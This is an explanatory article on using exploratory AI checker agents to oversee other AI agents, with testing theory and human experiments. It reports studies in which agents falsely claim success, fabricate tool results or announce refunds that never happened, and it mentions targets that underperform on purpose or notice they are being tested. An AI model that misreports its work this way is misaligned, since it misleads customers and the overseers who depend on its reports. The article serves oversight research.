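# Exploratory testing by AI agents as a way to oversee other AI agents

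## What exploratory testing is and how one AI agent can test another

Exploratory testing is a way of testing software in which the tester learns about a program, designs tests and runs them at the same time, so that the result of each test shapes the next. A fixed evaluation, by contrast, is a set of tests written in advance and run unchanged whatever the results. Human testers have used exploratory testing for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to give the tester's job to an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools and act over many steps. The system being tested is often an AI agent too. Here, "checker" means the testing agent and "target" means the tested system. The main question is whether a checker that explores finds more hidden failures than a fixed evaluation of the same target, where hidden failures are those that ordinary use and direct questions do not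 reveal. A second question is whether it still does so when the target is more capable than the checker.

### Exploration and written test cases

The term "exploratory testing" goes back to Cem Kaner, who used it in 1988 in his textbook *Testing Computer Software*. *History of Definitions of ET* (Bach, 2015) lists later definitions. In 1995 James Bach, a testing consultant, was teaching it as learning, planning and testing at the same time. Between 2003 and 2006, he and Kaner used the short definition "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". Kaner later published a longer definition, which grew out of two meetings of testers in 2006. It describes exploratory testing as a style that "emphasizes the personal freedom and responsibility of the individual tester" and treats learning, design, execution and the interpretation of results as activities that support each other throughout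 a project.

Traditional testing separates these activities. One person studies the specification and writes test cases, each with steps and an expected result, and then another person or a program runs them and compares the actual results with the expected ones. Itkonen (2011), in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, calls this test-case-based testing. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2015) argue in *Test Better by Exploring* that the important difference is how each approach handles the tester's knowledge. In test-case-based testing, the designer has to pass that knowledge on through the written cases, but much of what a good tester knows about users and their business is hard to write down. An exploratory tester uses each result immediately to design the next test.

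Written test cases allow a fair comparison between two versions of a program, and once automated they take little effort to repeat. Practitioners have claimed that exploration can be orders of magnitude more efficient in some situations, but experiments with human testers do not consistently support this. The two approaches also overlap, since a tester may follow a list of features and still explore within each one. In 2015 James Bach dropped the term "exploratory testing" from his teaching because he considered all testing exploratory to some degree.

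This kind of freedom is hard to manage. Jonathan Bach's *Session-Based Test Management* (2000) describes a remedy that, according to his brother James, the two of them developed at Hewlett-Packard. Testers work in sessions, which are uninterrupted blocks of about ninety minutes. Each session has a charter, a short written mission that states what to look into but not which tests to run. The tester keeps a session sheet with notes, bugs, open questions and a rough breakdown of time spent testing, investigating bugs and setting up. In the published example, the charter is to analyse the View menu of a mapping program. The tester zooms in and out with various map elements displayed, and records that the program asks for the second CD even though that CD is already in the drive.

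After the session, the test manager debriefs the tester on what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how the tester feels about it. When Jonathan Bach's team tried skipping debriefings, the session sheets became poor and the metrics meaningless. Bach also warned that a persuasive tester could fool the manager about the work, and this risk applies to AI checkers too.

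### Scalable oversight and the case for a checking agent

Scalable oversight refers to methods that aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, or write more code than anyone has time to read. It may also behave well in every situation its makers thought of and badly in others, and people cannot write a test for every situation. In an example from *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Alice asks an airline's customer-service agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. Its instructions and tool descriptions do not state that the person asking must own the reservation. A written test will catch this error only if somebody has already thought of the rule, set up the situation and stated the right outcome.

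A checking agent can hold thousands of conversations with the target and follow up on odd replies. Finding an input that makes a system misbehave may take a long search, but a person can often confirm the misbehaviour quickly from the transcript. The proposal relies on this difference, which lets people supervise a search they could never carry out by hand. However, a subtle error in a long piece of research, or deliberate underperformance, may be as hard to confirm as to find. Tools that automate the search already exist, including Anthropic's Petri.

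James Bach, one of the founders of exploratory testing, would not call such an agent a tester. "AI cannot behave responsibly. Only natural persons can," he wrote in *Satisfice Blog* in May 2026, and Kaner's definition does rest on the tester's responsibility. Bach's objection concerns who is accountable for the result and has little bearing on how many failures the agent finds. Having the agent search while a person writes the charter and accepts or rejects the report addresses much of the objection, but that person must be able to recognise a bad report.

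### One session, step by step

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that books travel. The agent searches for flights, reserves seats, calls a payment service and writes to the customer. The company gives a checker a test copy of this system, where the checker plays the customer, sets the payment service's replies and reads the payment records. The checker can hold up to sixty conversations with the agent. Its charter is to investigate what the agent tells customers when a payment goes wrong.

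The checker first sets the payment service to refuse the card and asks for a flight to Lisbon. The agent replies that the bank declined the card and offers to try another one, which is correct. But the reply repeats the service's error message almost word for word, which the checker notes. Perhaps the agent only passes on error messages and never checks whether any money moved. If so, it should make a mistake when a payment fails without an error message.

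For the next probe, the checker changes only the payment service, which now returns the status "ok" with an empty authorisation code and takes no money. The agent tells the customer that the flight is booked and that the airline has taken 240 euros from the card. The payment records show no charge, and the unpaid reservation will lapse at midnight.

A single run is not enough to establish a fault, because the charge might reach the records late or the real payment service might never send an empty code. The checker waits and reads the records again, then reads the service's documentation, which lists the empty code for payments that still need the bank's approval. It repeats the conversation twenty times, each from a clean start, and in five of them the agent reports a payment that did not happen. In twenty more conversations with a valid code, the agent's message is correct every time, which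 suggests that the empty code is the cause.

The report includes the shortest sequence of steps that produces the failure, the five transcripts beside the payment records, the failure rate, and a list of what the checker did not try. It also proposes a charter for another session, on payments that go through even though the agent sees a timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes such cases, in which an agent that retries without checking may perform the same action twice.

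A fixed evaluation of the same agent might contain fifty tests, such as booking a one-way ticket, changing a date, cancelling within a day and handling a declined card, each with the correct final state of the database. The agent would pass the declined-card test. The evaluation would include the empty code only if its author had thought of it, and even then a single run would miss the failure three times out of four. After the session, the company can add the case to the evaluation and run it several times on every new version.

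The example is invented, but researchers have measured something similar. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made tools fail in eight ways and classified Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies. Under a prompt like those of deployed agents, the model never misreported a failure that the tool had marked as an error. But when the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value, 45.3% of the replies were dishonest by the study's definition, meaning they asserted a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rates for the other silent failures were between 3.5% and 23.3%. A declined-card test is still useful because, as *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) notes, an agent may claim success even after a failure that was visible to it.

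In ordinary benchmark runs, too, agents report actions that did not happen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,797 runs of airline agents on τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. In 45% of the 393 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming that it had done the task. One agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database.

### Oracles, recall, false reports and budget

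Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the result is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing, for a given input, the correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. A written test case includes its oracle as the expected result. An exploratory tester has to find one while testing, but a partial oracle is often enough. A partial oracle can show that a result is wrong without showing what the right result would be. In the travel example, the checker has no reference answer, but it can compare the message announcing a charge with the records, which contain no charge.

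*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on Kaner's website, calls oracles heuristic devices that sometimes point to the wrong decision. In a 1987 experiment that Itkonen cites, human testers recognised only 70% of the failures they could have observed. Advani tried five AI judge models with five kinds of prompt on the τ²-bench runs, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges took the agents' confident closing messages as evidence of success. A checker that had read only the conversation about the Lisbon flight would probably have found nothing wrong. Better oracles are possible. *LogicHunter* (2026) calls the oracle problem a central obstacle to testing the software frameworks that agents run on, but its AI oracle reached 91% precision, and the system found 40 previously unknown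 bugs in three popular frameworks.

Experiments on checkers often measure recall and false reports. Recall is the share of known failures that the checker finds, so finding six out of ten is a recall of 60%. A false report describes a failure that does not exist, that nobody can reproduce, or that an earlier report already covered. Recall needs to be read alongside false reports, because a checker that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Quan and colleagues reviewed by hand the failures that several automated testing methods reported. They confirmed 161 of the 195 failures reported by their own method, AgenTest, and 16 of the 281 reported by MANTRA. A third method, IntellAgent, produced 93 conversations with a confirmed violation on one target, but 70 of them involved the same rule.

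The budget is the limit on the tests, actions, tokens or time a checker may use. Its size can change which method looks better. On one of the two models Quan and colleagues tested, IntellAgent was slightly ahead up to 178 runs, and AgenTest was ahead from there on.

### Why experimenters plant failures

Computing recall requires knowing how many failures a system has, which nobody knows for a real system, so experimenters plant failures deliberately. The same logic applies to faults in an agent's environment. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built tasks with known answers and made one tool call fail in each run, across 2,100 runs with four agents. The known answers let them tell whether an agent had recovered correctly, honestly admitted failure or fabricated a result. Agents fabricated results in 38.3% of runs where a tool returned incomplete data,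 and honestly admitted failure in 78.1% of runs where they were denied permission.

A planted fault sometimes has no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in 84 of the 307 runs where the incomplete-data fault was triggered, it changed nothing. A checker that doesn't report such a fault has made no mistake, so counting it as a miss understates the checker's recall.

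A more serious limit is that experimenters can plant only the failures they can imagine and build. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test graphical programs without any stated expected results, addresses this by drawing its defects from 3,595 real bug fixes and matching their mix of categories. An earlier benchmark injected one artificial bug for each written requirement, so its bugs may not resemble real ones. A similar collection of real failures is much harder to assemble for AI agents, because their failures often arise from training and no single edit records the fix.

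Planted failures also tend to come one at a time, each with a definite trigger, while natural ones may depend on a combination of circumstances. In Quan and colleagues' work, most of the bugs that AgenTest missed and other methods caught arose in long conversations where the customer wanted several things at once. Recall on planted failures is therefore good evidence for comparing two checkers on failures of that kind, but a checker that finds 80% of planted failures would not necessarily find 80% of the failures in a released model.

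### What the evidence has to settle

Advocates of exploratory checkers most often claim that they find more failures than a fixed evaluation on the same budget. Results from Quan and colleagues give this some support. In the same number of runs, the 278 handwritten tasks of τ²-bench exposed 5 broken rules on one target and 8 on the other, while AgenTest exposed an average of 20.3 and 27.7. But AgenTest is only partly exploratory. It derives the rules before testing starts, then uses earlier results to choose how the simulated customer should behave. When Quan and colleagues made that choice at random, the number of broken rules found on the first target over the full 1,512 runs fell only from 89 to 84. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from better tests rather than from adapting them to results. Researchers would need to compare tests of equal quality to show that exploration itself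 finds more failures.

Another claim is that exploration finds different failures from other methods, which could be true even if both found the same number. AgenTest found that the target broke 89 rules, and the other methods all missed 83 of these. Together, those methods found 26 broken rules, of which AgenTest missed 20. Anyone responsible for such an agent would therefore want to use AgenTest alongside the other methods.

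Scalable oversight depends most on whether a checker can find failures in a target stronger than itself. AgenTest does not show whether this is possible, because it used Claude Opus 5.5 to write its tests and judge conversations, while the targets ran on the lighter models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. A stronger target may fail less often, fail in ways the checker does not recognise, or notice that it is being tested.

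A checker could do well on all of these claims without showing how many failures remain. If the sixty conversations with the travel agent had turned up no failures, the company would not know whether the agent worked correctly or the checker had not asked for the flights that would expose the agent's failures.

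## Theory: when adaptive testing should find more than a fixed set of tests

Mathematical models of testing can show when an adaptive checker should beat a fixed evaluation, and what we can infer from a search that finds nothing. The oldest models compare two ways of choosing tests, neither of which reacts to results. They are still useful because they show what makes a set of tests good at finding failures, and an adaptive checker has to learn from its results how to choose such tests.

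### Random tests and tests by category

In random testing, the tester draws inputs at random from everything the program could receive. In partition testing, the tester first divides the possible inputs into categories and then runs one or more tests in each. Most people expect partition testing to do better, since the tester cannot skip a whole category.

If a share θ of all inputs fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For category-based testing, let θᵢ be the share of inputs in category i that fail. Each test in category i misses with probability 1 − θᵢ, and the product of these probabilities over all the tests is the probability of finding no failures.

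*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) compared random testing with testing by category in simulations with 25 or 50 categories and one test per category. The setup should have favoured testing by category, because the program had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all inputs in each category and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. But the difference between the methods was small. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) reports that 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests by category, so random testing was more efficient whenever drawing up the categories took more work than running seven extra tests.

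Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the model was biased against category-based testing, so they varied its settings. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as category-based testing, and the uniformity of the categories made little difference. But the gap widened when random inputs rarely fell in the failure-prone categories. Category-based testing then found a failure in 71% of trials and random testing in 48%, compared with 68% and 58% before. They concluded that categories help only by putting more tests where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that, for example, has failed before or makes its designer uneasy.

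*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) uses algebra to compare category-based testing with random testing. If all categories are the same size and get the same number of tests, category-based testing is never worse than random testing, and the two are equal when failing inputs are spread evenly across the categories. If the categories differ in size or get different numbers of tests, category-based testing can be worse. Suppose one category holds 90% of all inputs and a tenth of the inputs in that category fail, while no inputs in the other category fail. Ten random tests find a failure with probability 61.1%. Ten tests split evenly between the categories find one with probability 41%, because half of them are in the category with no failures. Nine tests in the large category and one in the small category find one with probability 61.3%.

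Matching the number of tests to the size of the category in this way is called proportional sampling. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), it is the only allocation that is never worse than random testing, whatever the program. But in an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a version with equally large categories and one test in each beat random testing by only about 7.5% on average. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and accept that other allocations may be better for testers who know something about this. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) is more favourable to categories and rejects as incorrect some of the earlier conclusions about their inefficiency. Under the formulas, testing by category can be better or worse than random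 testing, depending on where the failures lie, which an explorer tries to find out during testing.

### When cheap tests beat better ones

A targeted test usually takes longer than a random one, because someone has to work out what to target. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much longer it can take before it stops being worthwhile. In their model, the tests in a category either all fail or all pass. A random test takes one unit of time, while an ideal systematic tester takes c units per test but never tests the same category twice.

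Random testing covers new categories quickly at first, then slows down as more of its tests fall into categories it has already covered. With 100 equally large categories and c = 2, random tests have covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and systematic tests have covered 40%. Systematic testing catches up at 160 units, when both have covered about 80%.

To cover a share x of the inputs, where x is at least 63%, random testing is faster on average once c exceeds about 1/(ex(1 − x)), with e ≈ 2.718. That threshold is 4.1 for 90% coverage and 37 for 99%. These are upper bounds on the break-even value of c. With equally large categories, the break-even values are only about 2.6 and 4.7, and in Böhme and Paul's simulations the value for 99% coverage never exceeded 7. So if an AI checker spends ten times as much on each probe as a script that sends random customer messages, the script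 may well cover more of the inputs for the same money.

Systematic testing does better, however, when failures are concentrated in rare categories. Böhme and Paul simulated a program with 1,000 categories, most of which each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. On average, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of the program's 20 faults. A systematic tester could have spent up to 100 times as long on each test and still found as many. Hidden failures in a widely used AI agent are probably closer to this case, because ordinary use would already have revealed the common ones.

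Böhme and Paul also describe a simple adaptive tester. It starts with random tests, uses its results so far to estimate how long the next discovery will take, and switches to systematic tests once that estimate exceeds c. With 100 equal categories and c = 2, it switches after discovering 50 of them. On average, it discovers any given number of categories at least as soon as either method alone. The proof assumes that switching takes no time and that a single test is enough to tell whether a category fails. One test would not be enough for the travel agent, which misreported the missing payment in only 5 of 20 identical conversations.

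### A worked example with 300 probes

For example, a target might face 100 kinds of situation. It fails on 30% of probes of one kind and never fails on the other 99. The budget is 300 probes. A fixed evaluation that gives each kind three probes has a 66% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.7³).

An explorer first probes each kind once, which uses 100 probes and finds the fault 30% of the time. It also looks for warning signs, which are odd answers that are not failures, such as the error message that the travel agent repeated almost word for word. Suppose 60% of the faulty kind's non-failing answers are warning signs, compared with 5% of the answers from sound kinds. The explorer then runs 20 more probes on each kind that showed a sign and uses the remaining probes to test each of the other kinds once more.

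In 42% of sessions (0.7 × 0.6), the faulty kind passes its first probe but gives a sign. Twenty more probes then almost always find the fault, since the chance that they all miss it is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.001. In the remaining 28% of sessions, the faulty kind shows neither a failure nor a sign. False signs from about five sound kinds will have used up about 100 probes, leaving enough for a second probe of each unflagged kind. That probe finds the fault 30% of the time, which adds about 8 percentage points. The total is 30 + 42 + 8, or about 80%. Sessions with unusually many false signs run short of probes for the last step, but this lowers the total by only about one point.

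The explorer's advantage depends on how informative the signs are. If signs follow only 5% of the faulty kind's answers, the same rate as for the sound kinds, the explorer finds the fault in about half of all sessions, compared with 66% for the fixed evaluation. To match the fixed evaluation, it needs signs after roughly a third of the faulty kind's non-failing answers. In the worst case, ten sound kinds give signs and the faulty one doesn't. The explorer then uses all 200 remaining probes following false signs, and its chance of success stays at the 30% from its first pass. Checkers searching for behaviours planted in language models sometimes follow such false leads.

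An explorer can reduce this risk by giving up on a sign sooner. Ten probes, half as many, would still expose a flagged faulty kind 97% of the time. The explorer can also use a formal rule, such as Thompson sampling, to divide its budget between promising leads and everything else.

The example gives both testers the same list of 100 kinds of situation, so it leaves out another possible advantage of exploration. Results can reveal a kind that nobody had listed, as happened with the empty authorisation code. Something similar happens with AFL, a fuzzer, which is a program that sends other programs huge numbers of generated inputs. AFL keeps any input that triggers new behaviour and creates variations of it, so it can build on a discovery in a way that a fixed set of inputs cannot. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) reports a week-long run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. Just before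 the sixth hour, the number of execution paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it then rose suddenly and reached 5,392 by the end of the week.

### Why a fixed set of tests wears out

A fixed evaluation also becomes less effective as developers act on its results. Boris Beizer, who wrote textbooks on software testing, called this the pesticide paradox: after developers fix the bugs a method can find, the ones it misses remain. Suppose a program has ten faults and an evaluation can detect six of them. Once developers fix those six, the evaluation passes every time even though four faults remain, so its recall has fallen from 60% to zero.

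This matters most when developers use a clean result to decide whether to release a product. Hamlet and Taylor warned that once developers have corrected the faults a set of tests was designed to find, there is no reason to think those tests still mean anything. Fixes to language models may also be narrow, because further training on the prompts a model failed can correct its answers to those prompts without correcting its answers to close variants.

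Repeating old tests is still useful for checking whether a repaired fault has returned and for catching a fault that an earlier run missed by chance. In the 300-probe example, a second run of the fixed evaluation would find the fault in 66% of the cases where the first run missed it. The paradox applies to faults that the tests cannot reach at all.

An exploring agent avoids the problem only if its tests change. If it uses the same model and instructions on every version, it may keep trying the same ideas, and developers can exhaust those just as they can exhaust a written list of tests.

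### Estimating what remains

If tests are drawn independently at random, even a search that finds no failures gives some information about how common they are. If the sixty conversations with the travel agent had been a random sample of real ones, sixty successes would show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 4.9% of real conversations. If it failed more often than that, a sample of sixty would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

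The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test reveals a new type of failure is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This is the fraction of tests that would have revealed a new type if they had been run last, because no other test showed the same type. *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities* (2016) traces the formula to a 1953 paper by Good, who credited the ideas mainly to Alan Turing. The estimate is slightly too high on average because it gives the probability after n − 1 tests rather than n.

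Böhme treats testing as a search for species. A tester wants to know how many of a program's behaviours the tests have missed, just as an ecologist sampling insects in a rain forest wants to know how many species the sample has missed. In the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs after twelve hours and had found 447 paths exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. No input had crashed the program, and any crash would have counted as something new, so the chance that the next input would cause a crash was estimated to be at most 7 in a million.

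Another formula from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, puts the number of undiscovered species at about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. If a checker has seen six types of failure once and three types twice, the estimate is six undiscovered types.

Both formulas assume that the chance of hitting each type stays constant. An explorer deliberately changes those chances, and AFL does too, to a lesser extent. The Chao1 estimate of the number of paths AFL could reach in libjpeg-turbo was about 6,370 after twelve hours and about 5,200 after a day. The second estimate was too low, because AFL went on to find 5,392. In Böhme's tests on six programs, the estimates improved as the runs grew longer. AFL makes fewer discoveries over time, so its behaviour gradually approaches that of a fuzzer that doesn't adapt, but an AI checker with a few hundred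 probes will not get that far.

With so few probes, the estimate can be biased in either direction. Suppose a checker finds six types of failure once each in 300 probes, giving a Good–Turing estimate of 2%. It then reproduces each failure to confirm that it is real. Every type has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate drops to zero even though the checker has learned nothing about what it missed. If the checker instead has instructions never to repeat a failure, every type appears exactly once, and the estimate stays high even when nothing is left to find.

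*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the species framework as independent of the technique that generates the tests, but an explorer's results first need to be corrected for uneven sampling. One way is to give more weight to tests that were unlikely to be chosen. This requires knowing how likely each test was, which is hard to work out when a language model chooses them. A simpler solution is to reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen tests and base the estimate on those alone.

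Capture–recapture estimates the total number of failures from two testers' lists. If one tester finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. The second tester found a share m/n₁ of the first tester's failures, and the method assumes it found the same share of all failures. With lists of 20 and 15 failures and 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. The testers found 25 different failures between them, so about 5 remain.

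The estimate is accurate only if the testers work independently and each failure is about equally easy to find. In practice, some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose a target has 20 easy failures, which each tester has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each tester finds 22 failures, about 17 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is then about 29, less than half of the true 60. Two testers that run on the same model are especially likely to find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones.

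Adaptive testing can also break the independence between the testers. If the second tester reads the first one's report and looks elsewhere, their findings overlap less and the estimate of the total number of defects becomes too high. If it follows up on the first one's findings, the estimate becomes too low. Experiments with planted defects provide real data for trying the method.

None of these estimates covers failures that the testers could never trigger or would not recognise. Böhme compares this limit to that of a light trap, which may not attract insects that don't respond to light. If there had been another 40 failures that neither checker in the capture–recapture example could recognise, the estimate would still be about 29.

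### Discovery and prevalence

Finding a failure doesn't establish its prevalence, which is how often it happens in use. In the 300-probe example, an explorer that follows a sign to the faulty kind sees about six failures, a rate of 2%. The target would fail 0.3% of the time if users encountered all 100 kinds equally often, but only 0.003% of the time if the faulty kind came up once in 10,000 uses. The explorer's rate would be 2% in both cases because it reflects where the explorer chose to look.

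*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures, from operational testing, which imitates normal use. It compares the two by how reliable a program is after developers fix everything the tests found. The method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable than the other method would. For example, fixing ten faults that each affect one use in a million prevents ten failures per million uses, while fixing one fault that affects one use in a thousand prevents a thousand.

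Frankl and colleagues don't consider the severity of failures in this comparison. A rare failure that empties a customer's bank account may matter more than a common spelling mistake. Hamlet and Taylor argue that catastrophic failures justify a deliberate search, because it may be too late once they appear in ordinary use.

Measuring prevalence takes far more tests than most evaluations contain. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million requires about 4.6 million representative tests without a failure. One passing test in each of 100 categories gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Choosing representative tests also requires knowing how people will use the product. Chen and colleagues point out that developers of a new product often don't know this, and that usage may change after release.

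## Experiments with human testers

In theory, exploratory testing outperforms a fixed set of tests only if early results help the tester choose better tests later. Researchers first studied whether this happens in practice with human testers. Three of their experiments used jEdit, an open-source text editor, with extra defects planted in its code. Two found no significant difference in the number of defects found between exploration and written test cases. In the third, testers found more than four times as many defects by exploring. The results differ mainly because the third experiment required testers to write their test cases during the test session.

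### Cases written before the session

Itkonen ran the first jEdit experiment in 2007 with Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius. Each of 79 software engineering students tested the editor in two 90-minute sessions, exploring in one and following written test cases in the other, with the order reversed for one of the two groups. The first session covered a set of features with 25 planted defects, and the second covered a different set with 24. The students had written their own test cases beforehand, which took seven hours on average.

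The students found an average of 7.04 defects by exploring and 6.37 with written test cases. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time). Exploration's small lead came entirely from less serious defects. Across all students, exploration produced 352 valid reports of normal, minor or negligible defects, compared with 291 from written test cases. For severe or critical defects, it produced 204, compared with 212. The two methods did equally well on planted defects, and exploration led only on defects that jEdit already had.

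Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit, because 90 minutes might have been too short for students to make full use of their cases. The students worked unsupervised over several weeks and recorded their own hours. This time they found slightly more defects with written cases (6.06 per student, against 5.47 with exploration), but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.093). Writing the cases took 14.1 hours on average and running them took another 5.4, while exploration took 4.6 hours in total. Students found 1.49 defects per hour by exploring and 0.33 with written cases, or 1.32 if only the time spent running the cases is counted.

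Students who spent longer running their cases tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45). Among explorers, who spent between 1 and 13 hours, time and defects were almost unrelated (0.03). Weaker explorers may have taken longer, or most explorers may have run out of ideas early.

The two experiments don't establish that the methods are equally good. The replication had only a 39% chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed. Also, 48 of the 51 students used their written cases first, so they may have known the editor better, or been more tired, by the time they did exploratory testing.

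The replication also suggests that exploration and written test cases reveal nearly the same defects, at least when the same people use the same knowledge and test design techniques for both. The students found 46 different defects in total. They found 38 with both methods, two only by exploring and six only with written cases.

### Cases written during the session

A third experiment, reported in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014), produced a very different result. The participants were 46 students and 24 practitioners from three companies. Half of them tested jEdit by exploring it and half tested it with written cases, so nobody tried both methods. Everyone had the same user guide and 90 minutes, but the written-case group had to spend part of that time writing its cases. The explorers found 292 defects (8.34 each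 on average), and the written-case group found 64 (1.83 each).

Afzal and colleagues also sorted the defects by how many inputs or actions it takes to trigger them:

| What triggers the defect | Exploration | Written cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it is visible at once | 73 (25%) | 22 (35%) |
| One input | 117 (40%) | 27 (44%) |
| A combination of two inputs | 72 (25%) | 11 (18%) |
| A combination of three or more | 30 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
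| Total | 292 | 62 |

The written-case column adds up to 62 rather than 64, and the paper does not explain why. A separate breakdown by type of tester contains only 51 written-case defects, none of which needed three or more inputs. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the groups, and on any of the counts, explorers found nearly all the hardest defects. But people who have to write and run their cases in 90 minutes will probably write simple ones, so the table does not show that written cases are bad at finding complicated defects.

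### Which comparison matches a fixed evaluation

Preparation time explains most of the difference between the two results, as Afzal and colleagues suggest. The 2007 experiment gave both methods equal time to run tests, while Afzal's gave them equal total time, including preparation. If the seven hours of preparation count, exploratory testing was also far more efficient in the 2007 experiment. It found 7.04 defects in 1.5 hours, while the other method found 6.37 in 8.5 hours. Two other experiments that Itkonen reviews, one on mobile phone software and one on executable specifications, also found that informal testing was about as effective as systematic methods and took less effort.

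The 2014 comparison fits a tester who has 90 minutes, a new program and no existing tests. Developers of an AI system usually write a fixed evaluation once and run it on every new version, so the effort of writing it is spread over many runs. The 2007 comparison is therefore closer to their situation, and in it exploratory testing had no clear advantage in the number of defects found.

The hours from the replication give a rough idea of when written cases start to save labour. Exploring four successive versions would take 18.3 hours, compared with 14.1 hours to write the cases once. If the cases then ran automatically with almost no labour, they would take less total labour than exploring from the fourth version onwards. This estimate leaves out the work of automating and updating the cases, as well as the pesticide paradox, which makes repeated cases less useful over time.

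A person following a scripted test case can still notice something odd elsewhere on the screen, and Itkonen acknowledges that the 2007 experiment could not completely prevent students from exploring while they followed their cases. An automated evaluation checks only what its author specified, so exploration may have a larger advantage over it than these experiments suggest.

A Polish experiment came closer to a fixed evaluation in another way, because the testers received cases they had not written. *Analysis of Exploration Testing Approach and Conclusions from Implementation in Software Development* (Kędziora, Kałwak and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which had 30 professional testers from two companies in Wrocław, ten for each of three products. The testers explored their product for 15 minutes, took a short break and then ran the ready-made cases for 15 minutes.

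| Average defects per tester | Exploration | Written cases | Found only by exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports-streaming application | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Browser for smart televisions | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Program for checking smartphones | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Kędziora and colleagues describe exploration as slightly less effective, but on the streaming application testers found only half as many defects by exploring as by following the written cases. The design favoured the written cases. Testers always explored first, so they had already learned something about the product when they started on the cases, and the 15 minutes they had to explore is much shorter than a normal exploratory session. Kędziora and colleagues call their results illustrative.

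Even so, exploration found some defects that the written cases did not. Adding these raises the written-case totals by 17% to 27%, depending on the product. This is better evidence than the jEdit replication that exploration finds different failures. A likely reason is that the jEdit students wrote their own cases, so both methods drew on the same ideas, whereas the Polish testers could add ideas that the author of the cases had not had. An AI checker that explores a target after someone else has written the evaluation is in the same position as the Polish testers.

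All of these programs had many defects. Itkonen and Mäntylä estimate about six per thousand lines of code in one of jEdit's features, and warn that their results may not hold for software with very few. They suggest exploring first to remove most of the defects, then using more rigorous methods to find the rest. The reverse order is most relevant to hidden failures in AI systems, because an explorer usually has to find what an evaluation has already missed.

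### False reports

Written test cases led to more false reports than exploring did in all three jEdit experiments, though the difference was not always significant. The papers count incomprehensible reports as false too. In 2007, students submitted an average of 1.03 false reports when exploring and 2.08 with written cases. In the replication, the averages were 1.84 and 2.90, or 22.6% and 27.7% of all reports. Both differences were significant.

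Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that students with written test cases reported each mismatch between the screen and the expected result without asking whether several mismatches had the same cause. That would produce duplicate reports, as well as reports of nonexistent defects whenever a test case was itself wrong. An exploratory tester who tries to understand a failure before reporting it avoids some of these mistakes.

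In the 2014 experiment, the explorers submitted 27 false reports, compared with 44 from the written-case group, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.522). The paper's figures conflict here too, because its breakdown for explorers lists 35 false reports from students and 9 from practitioners, which add up to 44, the same as for the other group. The explorers also submitted far more valid reports, so false reports made up either 8% or 13% of their total, depending on which count is right, compared with 41% for the written-case group.

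### Bolton's objections

In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, a consultant who advocates exploratory testing, criticises the 2007 experiment. He notes that 63 of the students had no experience of testing and that only four had any training in it before the course. He argues that comparing two methods used by unskilled testers reveals little about either, just as novice jugglers would probably drop about as many balls as knives. He also objects that the paper mentions training in test case design but none in exploration. This objection is only partly fair, because Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing and report that both experiments used the same training.

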